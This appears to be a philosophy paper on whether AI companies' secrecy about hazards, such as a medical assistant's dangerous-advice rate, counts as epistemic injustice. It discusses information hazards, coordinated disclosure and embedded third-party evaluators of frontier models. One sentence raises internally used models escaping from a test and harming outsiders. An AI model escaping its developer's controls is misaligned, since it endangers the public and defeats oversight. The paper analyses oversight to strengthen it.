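Suppose a bystander never uses the system, but there is a 10% chance that it will break into her computer and destroy files worth 1,000 to her. She gains nothing and faces an expected loss of 100. She cannot refuse the risk, and only some of the familiar complaints apply to her.

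| Complaint | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Applies if the company caused her false belief or misleadingly left it uncorrected | Applies only if the company's public claims misled her |
| Failure to warn | Applies | Applies if a warning would help her, or someone else, to prevent the harm |
| Exploiting ignorance in a bargain | Applies if the terms take advantage of her ignorance | Does not apply, because she has made no bargain |
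| Risk without informed consent | Applies, but she could accept or refuse the risk if the company disclosed it | Applies, even if the company discloses the risk |

If the company published the 10% figure, users could stop using the system. The bystander would know about the danger but still be exposed to it. She would have reason to object even if the risk were 2%, because she gets nothing in return. The company's secrecy is part of her complaint, but she mainly objects to the risk itself.

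Telling users the truth might still protect the bystander. In the original example, informed users would give up the system, which would end the danger to her, but only because they face the risk too. If the system could harm only bystanders, users would gain 30 at no risk to themselves, and selfish ones would keep using it however much the company disclosed.

The FTC's unfairness test also fits her case awkwardly. She could not reasonably have avoided the injury, but the test weighs injuries against benefits to consumers. Suppose 1,000 users each gain 30 and face no risk, while 200 bystanders each face an expected loss of 100. The total benefit is 30,000 and the total expected loss is 20,000, so the system seems to do more good than harm. Comparing totals makes sense when the same people receive the benefits and bear the losses, but here the users benefit while the bystanders bear the risk.

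The FTC has sometimes considered harm to people other than buyers. In 1973 it settled with Philip Morris over free razor blade samples, which the company had distributed in a way that could let small children get hold of them. But it turned down a petition for fuller disclosure about the propellants in aerosol cans, a hazard that could affect people who had never bought one. It reasoned that scientific and legislative bodies with more relevant expertise or authority were already studying the question. That decision was about which institution should act and did not imply that non-buyers had no claim.

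Consumer law also works less well when one person buys a system and another bears its consequences. Glenn Rodriguez did not choose the program whose score helped keep him in prison, and he could not refuse the assessment. If the program's maker had exaggerated its accuracy, the authorities who relied on it could have complained as misled customers. Rodriguez, who was not a customer, would have had the more serious complaint.

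Secrecy can still make a bystander worse off. If she knew about the danger to her files, she could copy them. If she lost them, she might seek compensation, but only if she could find out that the AI system was responsible. The duty to warn already covers her missed chance to make copies, and the law already recognises that evidence matters to an injured person.

The wrong done to a bystander is harder to describe if she can take no precautions and has not yet lost anything. She has no purchase to reconsider, so she could use the information only to protest, vote or join others in demanding that the company stop. Kurtulmuş and Irzık's theory covers her need for this information because it includes the knowledge people require to take part in democracy, but a complaint about an unfair bargain or a missing product warning does not cover it.

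## When is withholding hazard information unjust, and when is it justified?

A bystander who could use hazard information only to protest or vote is still at a disadvantage without it. But not every such disadvantage is unjust. A habitual liar, for example, can't complain of injustice when nobody believes her. Byskov (2020), in *What Makes Epistemic Injustice an “Injustice”?*, proposes five conditions for picking out the unjust cases:

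1. Disadvantage: the person ends up worse off as a knower, or worse off socially or economically.
2. Prejudice: the treatment involves an unfair prejudice about the person.
3. Stakeholder: a decision affects the person, but others keep them from influencing it.
4. Epistemic: the person knows something relevant to that decision.
5. Social justice: the person already suffers from other social injustices.

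Byskov finds the disadvantage and prejudice conditions in Fricker's work and adds the other three. He illustrates two of his additions with a neighbour who offers him good advice about his tax return. Byskov does the neighbour no injustice by ignoring the advice, because the neighbour has nothing at stake. If Byskov owes the neighbour a lot of money and a mistake on the form would prevent repayment, the neighbour has some claim to be heard. But the neighbour loses that claim if he always fills in his own tax forms wrongly.

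Byskov concludes that at least two of the conditions must hold for an exclusion to be unjust, and that the injustice is greater when more of them do. Some conditions also matter more than others. For example, he thinks existing social injustice aggravates an exclusion more than the victim's relevant knowledge does.

His account is not entirely consistent. He says each condition "must" hold, which would make all five necessary. He also says that excluding a stakeholder is not an epistemic injustice unless the stakeholder has relevant knowledge, so it seems that not every pair of conditions is enough.

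### Applying the conditions to AI hazards

If a company hides how often its AI assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines, a user injured by that advice clearly meets the disadvantage condition. A user who has not yet been injured may not meet it, because Byskov thinks we can judge this kind of disadvantage only after the fact. That user's complaint has to rest on the stakeholder condition, which can hold before anything goes wrong.

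Byskov adds in a footnote that a stakeholder should be "overwhelmingly likely" to be affected. Few AI hazards meet that standard if only injury counts as being affected. At the company's estimated rate of dangerous advice, any particular user will probably come to no harm, so she meets the condition only if exposure to the risk also counts. That seems reasonable, since people go to some trouble to avoid small risks of serious injury, but Byskov leaves the problem of uncertainty for further work.

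The epistemic condition is harder to meet. Airline passengers have a great deal at stake, but Byskov doesn't think they should have a say in how to fly the plane, because most of them know nothing about flying. A company could say the same about its users and the testing of language models. But a passenger who hears that an engine is faulty knows enough to decide whether to board. Users likewise know what they rely on the assistant for and what else they could do, and some, such as pharmacists, have relevant expertise. If users are ignorant because the company hid its results, the company can hardly cite that ignorance as a reason to exclude them.

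Only some users meet the social justice condition. Byskov imagines an Ivy League graduate who is unfairly disbelieved on one occasion, and argues that this is not an epistemic injustice because the graduate usually gets more credibility than he deserves. By that reasoning, a wealthy user of the assistant has a weaker claim than a poor one, even if the same bad advice injures them both.

Corporate secrecy usually does not meet the prejudice condition, because the company hides its estimate from everyone and would do so whatever it thought of them. The exception is a company whose managers sincerely but unfairly believe that the public could not understand the estimate.

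The other four conditions are sometimes enough for an injustice even when there is no prejudice. Suppose a home carer has noticed that the assistant mixes up two heart medicines. Discrimination by employers has kept her in badly paid work, and she can't afford a doctor. The company keeps the assistant running without publishing its estimate or asking users what they have noticed, and the assistant's advice then makes her ill. Her case meets every condition except prejudice, so on Byskov's sliding scale she suffers a serious epistemic injustice.

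A well-off user who falls ill and knows nothing about medicines meets only the disadvantage and stakeholder conditions. Meeting two conditions should be enough for an epistemic injustice, but Byskov's remark about stakeholders implies that the user's exclusion is at most a democratic injustice.

Byskov does allow that people without relevant knowledge can suffer an epistemic injustice. If racist bias keeps some black people's experience of discrimination out of public knowledge, others in the community may not realise that biased institutions are holding them back. Similarly, if the company dismissed the carer's reports out of prejudice and so never warned anyone else, it would wrong the other users too. But the injustice to them would depend on the earlier injustice to her, so this exception doesn't cover a company that only withholds its own test results.

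Even the carer's case is only partly about secrecy, because the company could publish its estimate and still ignore what she knows. Secrecy makes her exclusion worse, since she can't object to a decision she has never heard of, but Byskov's conditions mainly concern the exclusion itself.

The four conditions also don't depend on the company's reasons for withholding information. The carer would meet them even if publishing the information would have led to deaths.

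### Reasons for keeping a hazard secret

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) is about risks that arise from spreading true information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. If a red team finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, publishing the prompt would mostly help poisoners. Sometimes just drawing attention to a weakness is dangerous, because attackers then know where to look.

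Bostrom's category of information hazards is broad enough to include the risk that competitors will obtain a firm's intellectual property and the risk that embarrassing facts will damage somebody's reputation. Calling a test result an information hazard, then, isn't enough alone to justify hiding it. We need to know whom its release would hurt and whether the company could publish a safer version. In the nerve agent case, the company could say that its safeguards had failed, and how seriously, without publishing the prompt.

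Privacy is a good reason to withhold the records that a company uses to learn about hazards, since many of these records are private conversations. Someone who asked an AI assistant about HIV medicines has not agreed to appear in a safety report. But privacy is seldom a reason to withhold the number of dangerous answers the assistant gave, unless there were so few that readers could identify the people involved.

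Companies also need time to find out whether a reported hazard is real, because a false warning about the assistant might lead a patient to stop taking a combination of medicines she needs. The nine days Anthropic took to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip are easy to defend for this reason, but a year would not be. A company can also say that it is investigating a possible danger before it knows whether the danger is real.

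Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold a new training method, but not an error rate, because competitors would learn little from the error rate about how to build a better assistant. Hiding it mostly protects the company from its customers' reactions.

### A secret with a deadline

Computer security has a well-established way of keeping a danger secret for a limited time. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maker. The maker confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and the details become public after users have had a chance to install it. If the finder published the details immediately, attackers could use the flaw before anyone could fix it.

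Without a deadline, a maker could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and would have less reason to repair it. In 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, gave makers 90 days to release a repair. If a maker met the deadline, Project Zero normally waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details; if not, it normally published anyway. The maker had only seven days when attackers were already using the flaw, because secrecy was no longer protecting users.

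Keeping a software flaw secret for a fixed period, such as 90 days, while its maker repairs it is easy to justify to the people kept ignorant, because the secrecy is for their benefit and it ends. This practice works less well for AI hazards. The finder of a software flaw is often an outsider who can publish without the maker's consent, but an AI company usually finds its own hazards, so nobody else can enforce a deadline. Some hazards also have no known repair. If the company doesn't know how to stop its assistant from giving dangerous advice, waiting 90 days will not make the announcement safer.

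The company can, however, reduce the danger while it works on a solution, for example by stopping the assistant from answering questions about combining medicines. If it says it needs time for a repair but leaves the feature running without a warning, users bear all the risk of the delay.

### Can people judge the policy of secrecy?

People cannot examine a secret to decide whether it is justified, because then it would no longer be a secret. The philosopher Sissela Bok, in *Secrets* (1982), and the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), argue that people should still be able to know about and judge the policy of secrecy, even when they can't know what it conceals. Thompson calls this second-order publicity. Drivers, for example, can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing which cars they are.

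Thompson wants citizens or their representatives to actually discuss a policy of secrecy, and doesn't think it enough for officials to imagine how they would defend it. He was writing about governments, and a company doesn't normally owe the public a debate about its private affairs. But a company that exposes people to a danger they can't refuse has a kind of power over them, so it is reasonable to ask for public discussion of its secrecy about that danger.

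Coordinated disclosure passes the test well. Software users can read the rules and argue about whether 90 days is too long. In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announced, about a week after reporting a flaw, the product affected, its maker and the date the deadline would expire. The public then knew that a secret existed and when it was due to end, but not how to exploit the flaw.

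The company with the medical assistant would find the test much harder to pass. It would have to announce that it measures how often its assistant gives dangerous advice but does not tell users the result. Many users would then demand the result or leave. The policy works only if people don't know about it, which is a good sign that they would not accept it.

A policy can pass the test of public debate and still be unfair. If most users spoke English, they might vote to spare the company the expense of translating warnings into Vietnamese. The result would still be unjust under theories that require knowledge to be distributed fairly. Public debate about a secrecy policy is therefore a safeguard, but it can't replace an account of what people are entitled to know.

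### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators see some information that the public can't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators are to examine this material and give the public "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. They act as trustees, holding knowledge on behalf of people who don't have it.

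The first team is six people from METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their roles differ, and Goodfire, for example, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organisation's terms in some detail. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms from Apollo Research.

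| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people on site, with employee-like access | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed questions | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Redaction | In METR's November reports, Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
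| Publication | METR publishes its results and can say whether its findings depend on redacted material | Two public reports, which can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | A public report with no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with bad news may well stay away. OpenAI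 replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These terms are still much better than earlier ones. METR did its first evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and, according to *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

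### What the evaluators have been able to tell the public

Outsiders with access to private material have already corrected what Anthropic told the public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in a risk report, that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds but found the reported evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

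The next case involves two versions of Anthropic's risk report. In August, the public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR, which saw both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. The public statement was not exactly false, but only someone who had seen the private version could tell readers how close the estimate was to two.

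METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Such information is a trade secret, and if faster AI research is dangerous, it is also an information hazard. Withholding it may then protect the public, but it also protects Anthropic's market position, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

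On November 27, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Anthropic's redactions partly pass Bok's and Thompson's test. There is a good deal of second-order publicity, since the public knows that Anthropic removed evidence, the reason it gave and which conclusions were affected. But Anthropic decides the policy and Parliament can only discuss it. The committee also can't check whether the redacted passages fit the stated reason. There is an option between refusal and publication. The British government, for example, shows secret intelligence to a small parliamentary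 committee that is not free to publish it.

### Can trustees know on other people's behalf?

For some hazards, a trustworthy evaluator could answer much of the complaint about secrecy. An ordinary person can't take precautions against AI research that moves too fast. She mainly needs to know whether it is happening and how worried to be, so that she can vote or protest. METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate gives her much of this, even if she can't see the evidence, provided she has good reason to trust the people who checked it.

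That reason is not yet as strong as it could be. Gyges objects that METR has close social ties to AI companies' staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses the ties. Gyges wrote before the October terms, which stop Anthropic from vetoing a report, but the more basic point about authority still holds. An AI company that volunteers access can presumably withdraw it, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. A legal trustee also owes duties to the beneficiaries, who can sue. The people exposed to AI hazards did not choose METR and have no comparable way to hold it to account.

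Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. An evaluator who knows about a danger but can't get anyone to act on it does little for the people at risk.

In the medical assistant case, sharing the estimate privately with trustees would be almost useless to users, who need the warning when they ask about their medicines. It also wouldn't help the carer to be heard unless the evaluators collected reports from users as well as from the company.

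An evaluator could help people at risk much more if it were free to warn them without the company's permission. Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such models can still harm outsiders if they escape from a test. If Transluce found that one of them was likely to cause such harm, the people in danger might hear about it only if OpenAI or the committee decided to tell them.

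## Does calling the secrecy epistemic injustice add moral content?

If Transluce found a danger and the people at risk never heard about it, they could complain in ordinary words that nobody had warned them. Calling this an epistemic injustice might help us understand the wrong better, or it might only make the complaint sound more serious.

A label adds moral content if it helps us identify a wrong, a victim or a duty that we would otherwise miss. It adds rhetorical force if it makes people take the same wrong more seriously. The term "sexual harassment" did both for women like Carmita Wood, because an official who heard it could conclude that they had a good reason to quit their jobs. Calling a late train a betrayal adds only rhetorical force, because the railway still owes the passenger no more than a refund.

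### Contributing and contesting

Defenders of the label could say it adds four claims. A company that hides a hazard wrongs people even if no accident follows. It wrongs them both as consumers and as people who inquire and contribute knowledge. It takes away their power to contest decisions about the hazard. And it owes them a chance to investigate as well as the facts it already has.

The idea of a contributor comes from Fricker's *Epistemic Contribution as a Central Human Capability* (2015). Mudd and Bobadilla explain that in it she redescribed her two original kinds of injustice as ways of wrongly frustrating people's capability to contribute to shared knowledge.

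Secrecy stops people from receiving knowledge, whereas Fricker's capability is about giving it. Mudd and Bobadilla suspect that she stressed giving because she did not want to portray disempowered people as passive recipients of other people's wisdom. But people often need to receive knowledge before they can give it. Many philosophers think that people should assert something only if they know it or have good reason to believe it. McGlynn cites Jason Stanley's argument that, if so, an unfair distribution of knowledge leads to an unfair distribution of the standing to assert things and act on them. The home carer who noticed the medical assistant's error can report what she saw, but she can't properly say how dangerous the assistant is unless the company shares its estimate.

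The idea of contesting decisions comes from Fricker's 2013 article *Epistemic justice as a condition of political freedom?* According to MIT's 2014 course notes on the article, she shares the republican view that people are not free if a ruler leaves them alone only by "grace and favour". On this view, freedom requires security against interference, and therefore some way to contest it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit set three conditions for contesting a decision properly. People must be able to contest it through debate and not just bargaining, they need suitably diverse representatives, and the setting must be free of pressures such as intimidation. Fricker adds testimonial and hermeneutical justice, because nobody gets a fair hearing from people who unjustly disbelieve or fail to understand them. In one of her examples, a police officer stops a young black driver and, out of racial prejudice,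 doubts that he owns his car.

That driver knows what he is contesting, but secrecy keeps people from learning that there is anything to contest. Fricker's argument therefore covers secrecy only with the added condition that people can find out about decisions that expose them to danger. The condition is plausible, but someone who shares Pettit's view of freedom could accept it without mentioning epistemic injustice.

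### Silence and a ban on testing

Comparing matched cases can show whether calling the secrecy an epistemic injustice adds anything to the familiar complaints of deception, failure to warn and risk without consent. If two companies hide the same fact and the same number of people fall ill, any moral difference between them must come from something other than the fact hidden or the number of people harmed.

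Two hypothetical companies, Arden and Bexley, each have a medical AI assistant that gives dangerous advice in one in 2,000 conversations about combining medicines. Both companies know the figure and tell nobody, and 40 users of each assistant fall ill. Only Bexley forbids outside testing, and it closes a pharmacologist's account when she starts to investigate. She would have needed a year to finish, and the 40 users would have fallen ill before then, so the ban causes no extra injuries.

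Bexley still seems to behave worse, and deception explains part of the difference. A seller who paints over a crack is more like a liar than one who merely fails to mention it, and Bexley's ban is somewhat like painting over the crack. Its users could complain about that. The information asymmetry can't explain the difference, because each company knows the figure and its users do not. Failure to warn and risk without consent can't explain it either, because they are the same in both cases.

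The pharmacologist could not, because she suspects the truth and has never relied on the assistant's advice. Domination does not explain her complaint either, because both companies have the power to close her account and so dominate her equally, but only Bexley has used that power. The simplest explanation is that Bexley interferes with her. But companies close accounts for many reasons, such as unpaid bills, and most closures are harmless. Closing hers is worse because it stops her from finding out about a danger to other people.

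Calling the secrecy an epistemic injustice draws attention to people whose inquiry it interferes with, whom the consumer's complaint of "unfair information asymmetry" overlooks. A sceptic can reply that liberals have defended free inquiry for centuries without needing a special kind of injustice. That seems right, because the value of free inquiry already protects these people.

The pharmacologist's complaint doesn't depend on there being a danger. If Bexley's assistant were perfectly safe and the company banned testing because it disliked scrutiny, its users would have little to complain about, but she would still have a complaint unless the company had a good reason for the ban, such as keeping out attackers.

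### Telling investors but not users

A third company, Corley, has the same estimate as Arden, and the same number of its users fall ill. But Corley privately tells its largest investors about the danger. Its users know as little as Arden's do, yet many people would think Corley had treated them worse.

Part of this reaction is to what the briefing reveals. Corley evidently thought the estimate was reliable enough to share and found a way to explain it, so it can't use uncertainty or complexity as an excuse. If Arden was equally confident in its estimate, it is equally to blame for not warning its users, though this is harder to prove.

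Even so, Corley told its investors, whose money was at risk, but not the users whose health was at risk. Deception, failure to warn and risk without consent do not explain what is wrong with this choice, because Arden's users can make all three complaints too. A theory of fair distribution explains it better, because who needs the information matters to fairness. But the inequality can't be the whole problem, since keeping the information from investors too would help nobody. Corley's later users would even be better off than Arden's if the investors pressed Corley to repair the assistant.

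A difference in standing remains. Fricker's 2015 paper draws on Elizabeth Anderson's view that justice requires citizens to relate to each other as equals. Corley acts as if it must answer to its investors but need not inform its users. Disrespect and domination are both familiar complaints, and the second applies because investors can question managers and vote on directors while users can't. The epistemic description adds that people need knowledge to use their formal powers. Arden's investors have the same powers as Corley's, but they can't ask about a danger they have never heard of.

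Corley's briefing has to be private for the comparison to work, because anyone can read a listed company's annual report. But such reports are written for investors, who need different information from users. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed in their filings. It counts an incident as missed if no filing named that type of risk, and cautions that a missed incident does not show that the company breached a duty. A company's duty to inform investors depends on what is important to the company as a whole. An error that ruins a patient's health may hardly affect the value of a large company, so the company could tell its investors everything the law requires and still give users no useful warning.

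### When nobody gets hurt

Now suppose that nobody falls ill. Arden hides its estimate as before, while a fourth company, Dunmore, publishes the same figure and its users decide to accept the risk. Arden has still wronged its users, because they did not consent to the risk and Dunmore's users did. The ordinary complaint already covers this lack of consent, so calling the secrecy an epistemic injustice is not needed to explain why it wrongs people even without an accident.

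Philosophers disagree about whether an epistemic injustice has to be an event. Beverley holds that a hermeneutical injustice occurs only when someone tries to make a harmful experience intelligible. Radi (2022), in *Injusticia hermenéutica*, objects that on this view Carmita Wood would stop being a victim whenever she was asleep or distracted, and a society could prevent the injustice by keeping potential victims too busy to think about their experiences. Radi concludes that hermeneutical injustice is a state of affairs and not an event. That seems the better view of Wood's case. If it also held for other kinds of epistemic injustice, people could suffer one before they had any idea that a hazard existed. But for Arden's users, this wrong would largely coincide with the lack of consent.

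A bystander has consented to neither company's risk, so consent does not distinguish the two companies in her case. Suppose both assistants might also damage the computer files of someone who has never used either. She has no way to protect the files, and in the end nothing happens to them. She can write to her representative about Dunmore or join a campaign against it, but she does not know that Arden's assistant threatens her.

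The bystander's lost power to contest the risk accounts for that difference, and no consumer complaint does. Here, Fricker's 2013 argument, with the extra condition about information, adds something substantial to "unfair information asymmetry". Most of what it adds comes from the idea of domination, though. A company's unchecked power over the bystander is bad for her, and secrecy helps to keep that power unchecked.

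### Would publishing everything be enough?

Suppose Arden publishes all its test results. The information asymmetry disappears, but the home carer may still know something the company doesn't. If nobody at Arden tested the assistant on those two heart medicines, the results won't include the error she noticed. Arden would also have to let outsiders run tests, and take reports from people like her, before anyone could connect her observation with similar ones.

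The sceptic can derive most of these new duties from safety, without a theory of epistemic contribution, even though they look like new moral content. A careful manufacturer investigates complaints about its product, and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated a seller's failure to generate critical data as potentially unfair.

If Arden's own tests were so thorough that no outsider could improve on them, safety would give Arden no reason to listen to the carer. On Fricker's view, society might still owe her the chance to contribute, but only up to the basic level that equal standing as a citizen requires. It is hard to believe that someone loses this standing because a software company has no form for reporting errors. The claim is more convincing when a legislature writing rules for medical assistants accepts only the companies' figures as evidence, because the carer then has no part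 in a public decision about a risk she runs. So the duty to let people contribute has some force apart from safety, but mainly in public decisions.

### Is the epistemic part incidental?

Fricker (2007) sets aside the distribution of epistemic goods, such as information, on the grounds that their being epistemic is incidental. Her reason looks plausible if we compare two captains of leaking ferries. One gives life jackets only to first-class passengers, and the other tells only first-class passengers about the leak. Both favour first-class passengers in protecting people from drowning, and we could condemn either captain for that without a theory of knowledge.

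Coady replied, as Irzık and Kurtulmuş quote him, that it is "not at all incidental" that information and education are epistemic goods. The ferry example gives him some support. A second-class passenger can see that she has no life jacket and demand one, but if she doesn't know about the leak, she can't demand to be told about it. People can be unaware of their own ignorance, and this can prevent them from complaining about it.

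This distinguishes information from most other goods, and it explains why secrecy is so effective at preventing challenges. But we already account for it in ordinary moral judgments. We blame swindlers partly because their victims do not know there is anything to object to. American courts often start the time limit for a lawsuit only when the victim discovers the injury or should have discovered it. Coady may therefore be right that the harm is distinctively epistemic without having found a wrong that others had overlooked.

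### If every withheld fact counted

Poker players may hide their cards, and restaurants may keep their recipes secret. If every withheld fact were an epistemic injustice, the term would not help us distinguish wrongful secrets from acceptable ones like these. The distributive account avoids this problem by counting secrecy as an epistemic injustice only when it leaves people with less than a fair share of information, but we then need a theory of fairness to determine which secrets are wrong.

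Some writers use the term "epistemic injustice" very broadly. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats epistemic justice in generative AI as a question of who gets correct information and who can respond to errors. It points out that experts can often spot a source that a chatbot has invented, while other users can't. This is a serious problem, and the paper recommends sensible remedies, such as linking claims to evidence and showing uncertainty. But someone who had never heard of epistemic justice could recommend the same remedies for the same reasons.

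The philosopher Ian James Kidd (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice: Caution and Complexity*, warns against using the term for "anything epistemically bad". Other moral concepts may fit a case better, and using this one by habit can hide the details. Kidd also warns against making the concept too narrow, such as by requiring every epistemic injustice to be systematic. His view leaves room for applying the term to companies, but anyone who does so needs a reason to prefer it to "deception" or "failure to warn".

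Radi argues that the wrong label can also lead to the wrong remedy. Anderson has compared this kind of philosophy to medicine, which starts with symptoms and needs a diagnosis before choosing a treatment. Radi describes a government that claims to consult indigenous communities about a mining project on their land. The consultation starts after the work does, leaves out some community members, and provides incomplete information in language that is hard to understand. Ángeles Eraña has called similar treatment of communities affected by Mexico's Maya Train railway a hermeneutical injustice.

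Radi agrees that such treatment is unjust but denies that it is hermeneutical injustice, because the problem is that the communities are being deliberately silenced, not that anyone has difficulty understanding an experience. If we call it a failure of understanding, we may recommend better listening, which will not stop a company that wants the land. An AI company could likewise respond to a charge of epistemic injustice by holding listening sessions with its users while leaving a dangerous assistant running.

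This objection is most damaging to the claim that secrecy is a hermeneutical injustice. Someone who calls secrecy a distributive injustice would ask for information and research, both of which would help. Still, Radi lists Coady's account among the extensions that have stretched Fricker's original boundaries, and thinks the concepts stop being useful once they apply to everything.

### Losing sight of prejudice

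People who have suffered no injustice can also invoke a broad concept of epistemic injustice. Callum Downes has argued that members of the English Defence League, an Islamophobic far-right group, suffer hermeneutical injustice because they are marginalised and their idea of Britishness is disappearing. Radi replies that their exclusion is not arbitrary and may even be fair. Similarly, if the public doubted an AI company's safety reports, its managers might claim to be victims of prejudice against industry research.

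Critics also worry about the people Fricker's theory was meant to help. McGlynn recounts how a white shop assistant signalled to the black legal scholar Patricia Williams that the shop was closed, although Williams could see white customers inside. When she later told people what had happened, some doubted that race had played much part in it. A wealthy person who doesn't know how often an AI assistant makes mistakes also has a complaint, but it has little in common with hers. Fricker urged that her original categories be kept strict, partly to keep cases like Williams's in view.

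A related complaint is that dominant groups have appropriated these concepts from marginalised groups or turned them to their own purposes. Clanchy (2026), in *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping*, attributes this complaint to a discussion by Veli Mitova. Using the concepts on behalf of legislators and shareholders could make the problem worse. But Clanchy also mentions critics who think the literature has neglected class, and a secret that is most dangerous to people who can't afford a doctor would be a reasonable subject for them.

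These arguments do not settle the empirical question of how far using the term more broadly would divert attention from racism and sexism. The risk is a good reason to say which kind of epistemic injustice one means. "Distributive epistemic injustice" is clumsy, but readers are unlikely to think it describes what happened to Williams.

### Information instead of a doctor

David Ludwig objects to the priorities of the whole field, an objection Clanchy calls, in Ludwig's phrase, the challenge of distorting agendas. Because attention is limited, work on epistemic justice can push aside material justice, which often affects people's livelihoods more directly. Ludwig thinks this is especially likely when philosophers treat epistemic injustice purely as a lack of recognition. Powerful people who have to concede something tend to offer recognition because, as Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò observes, it requires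 them to give up the least. PhilPapers lists a forthcoming paper by Ludwig called *It's a Shame That You Can't Afford Rent, But We Can Offer Epistemic Compensation*.

The home carer's case shows how this might happen with AI. Above all, she needs a doctor. A company could apologise for withholding information from her, publish its error rates and invite her to join a panel, all for much less than it would cost to repair the assistant or compensate the people it has harmed.

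Clanchy answers Ludwig by asking why it matters so much that officials understand people. Often the reason is what Clanchy calls hermeneutical gatekeeping, in which someone controls a good that people need and provides it only if they can make something about themselves understood. Wood had to explain herself because New York did not pay unemployment benefits to people who had left their jobs entirely voluntarily. With a generous basic income, she would not have needed an official to understand why she quit. Being unable to explain yourself is in this respect like being poor, which matters so much because people have to pay for food and housing.

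In cases like Wood's, working for epistemic justice is also a way of working for material justice. Clanchy mentions a parallel argument by Michael Doan about Flint, Michigan, where the state had appointed emergency managers to run the financially distressed city. When residents reported that their water was contaminated, the managers gave them too little credibility. This mattered so much because the managers controlled the supply of safe water.

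Clanchy defends work on only some epistemic injustices, and ordinary corporate secrecy isn't among them. Most users of a medical assistant are not trying to explain themselves to anybody. The argument comes closer to fitting a user who has fallen ill and wants compensation. She has to show that the assistant's advice caused her illness, and the company has the records that could prove it. This is not hermeneutical gatekeeping, because she lacks evidence rather than concepts. But like the victims of gatekeeping, she loses a material good because she can't perform an epistemic task, in her case because of the company's secrecy.

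Clanchy's proposed remedy also applies here. Clanchy suggests helping people satisfy gatekeepers and, where possible, removing the gates. The company could give the injured user its records, or a public fund could pay anyone who fell ill after following the assistant's advice, without requiring proof of the cause. The fund would help her even if the records stayed secret, which suggests that Ludwig is right to ask what people need before asking what they should know. However, the fund would not warn future users.

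Táíwò also worries that philosophers invent a special "epistemic" harm when the usual forces and incentives explain how people communicate. Clanchy replies that "epistemic" may just identify the kind of task people have to perform. This modest reading suits the AI case. If a company hides an error rate to protect its sales, its behavior needs no special explanation, and calling the result epistemic only specifies the kind of task its users cannot perform.

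### Choosing a concept for the purpose

These objections assume that we must choose one description of the secrecy. Catala (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?*, compares concepts to beams of light, each of which illuminates one area and leaves others dark. Catala's subject is the difference between epistemic injustice, which includes incidental cases, and epistemic oppression, which covers only systematic ones. Catala wants to keep both concepts. Kristie Dotson likewise wrote that accounts of epistemic injustice "can stand side by side, useful for different kinds of analyses".

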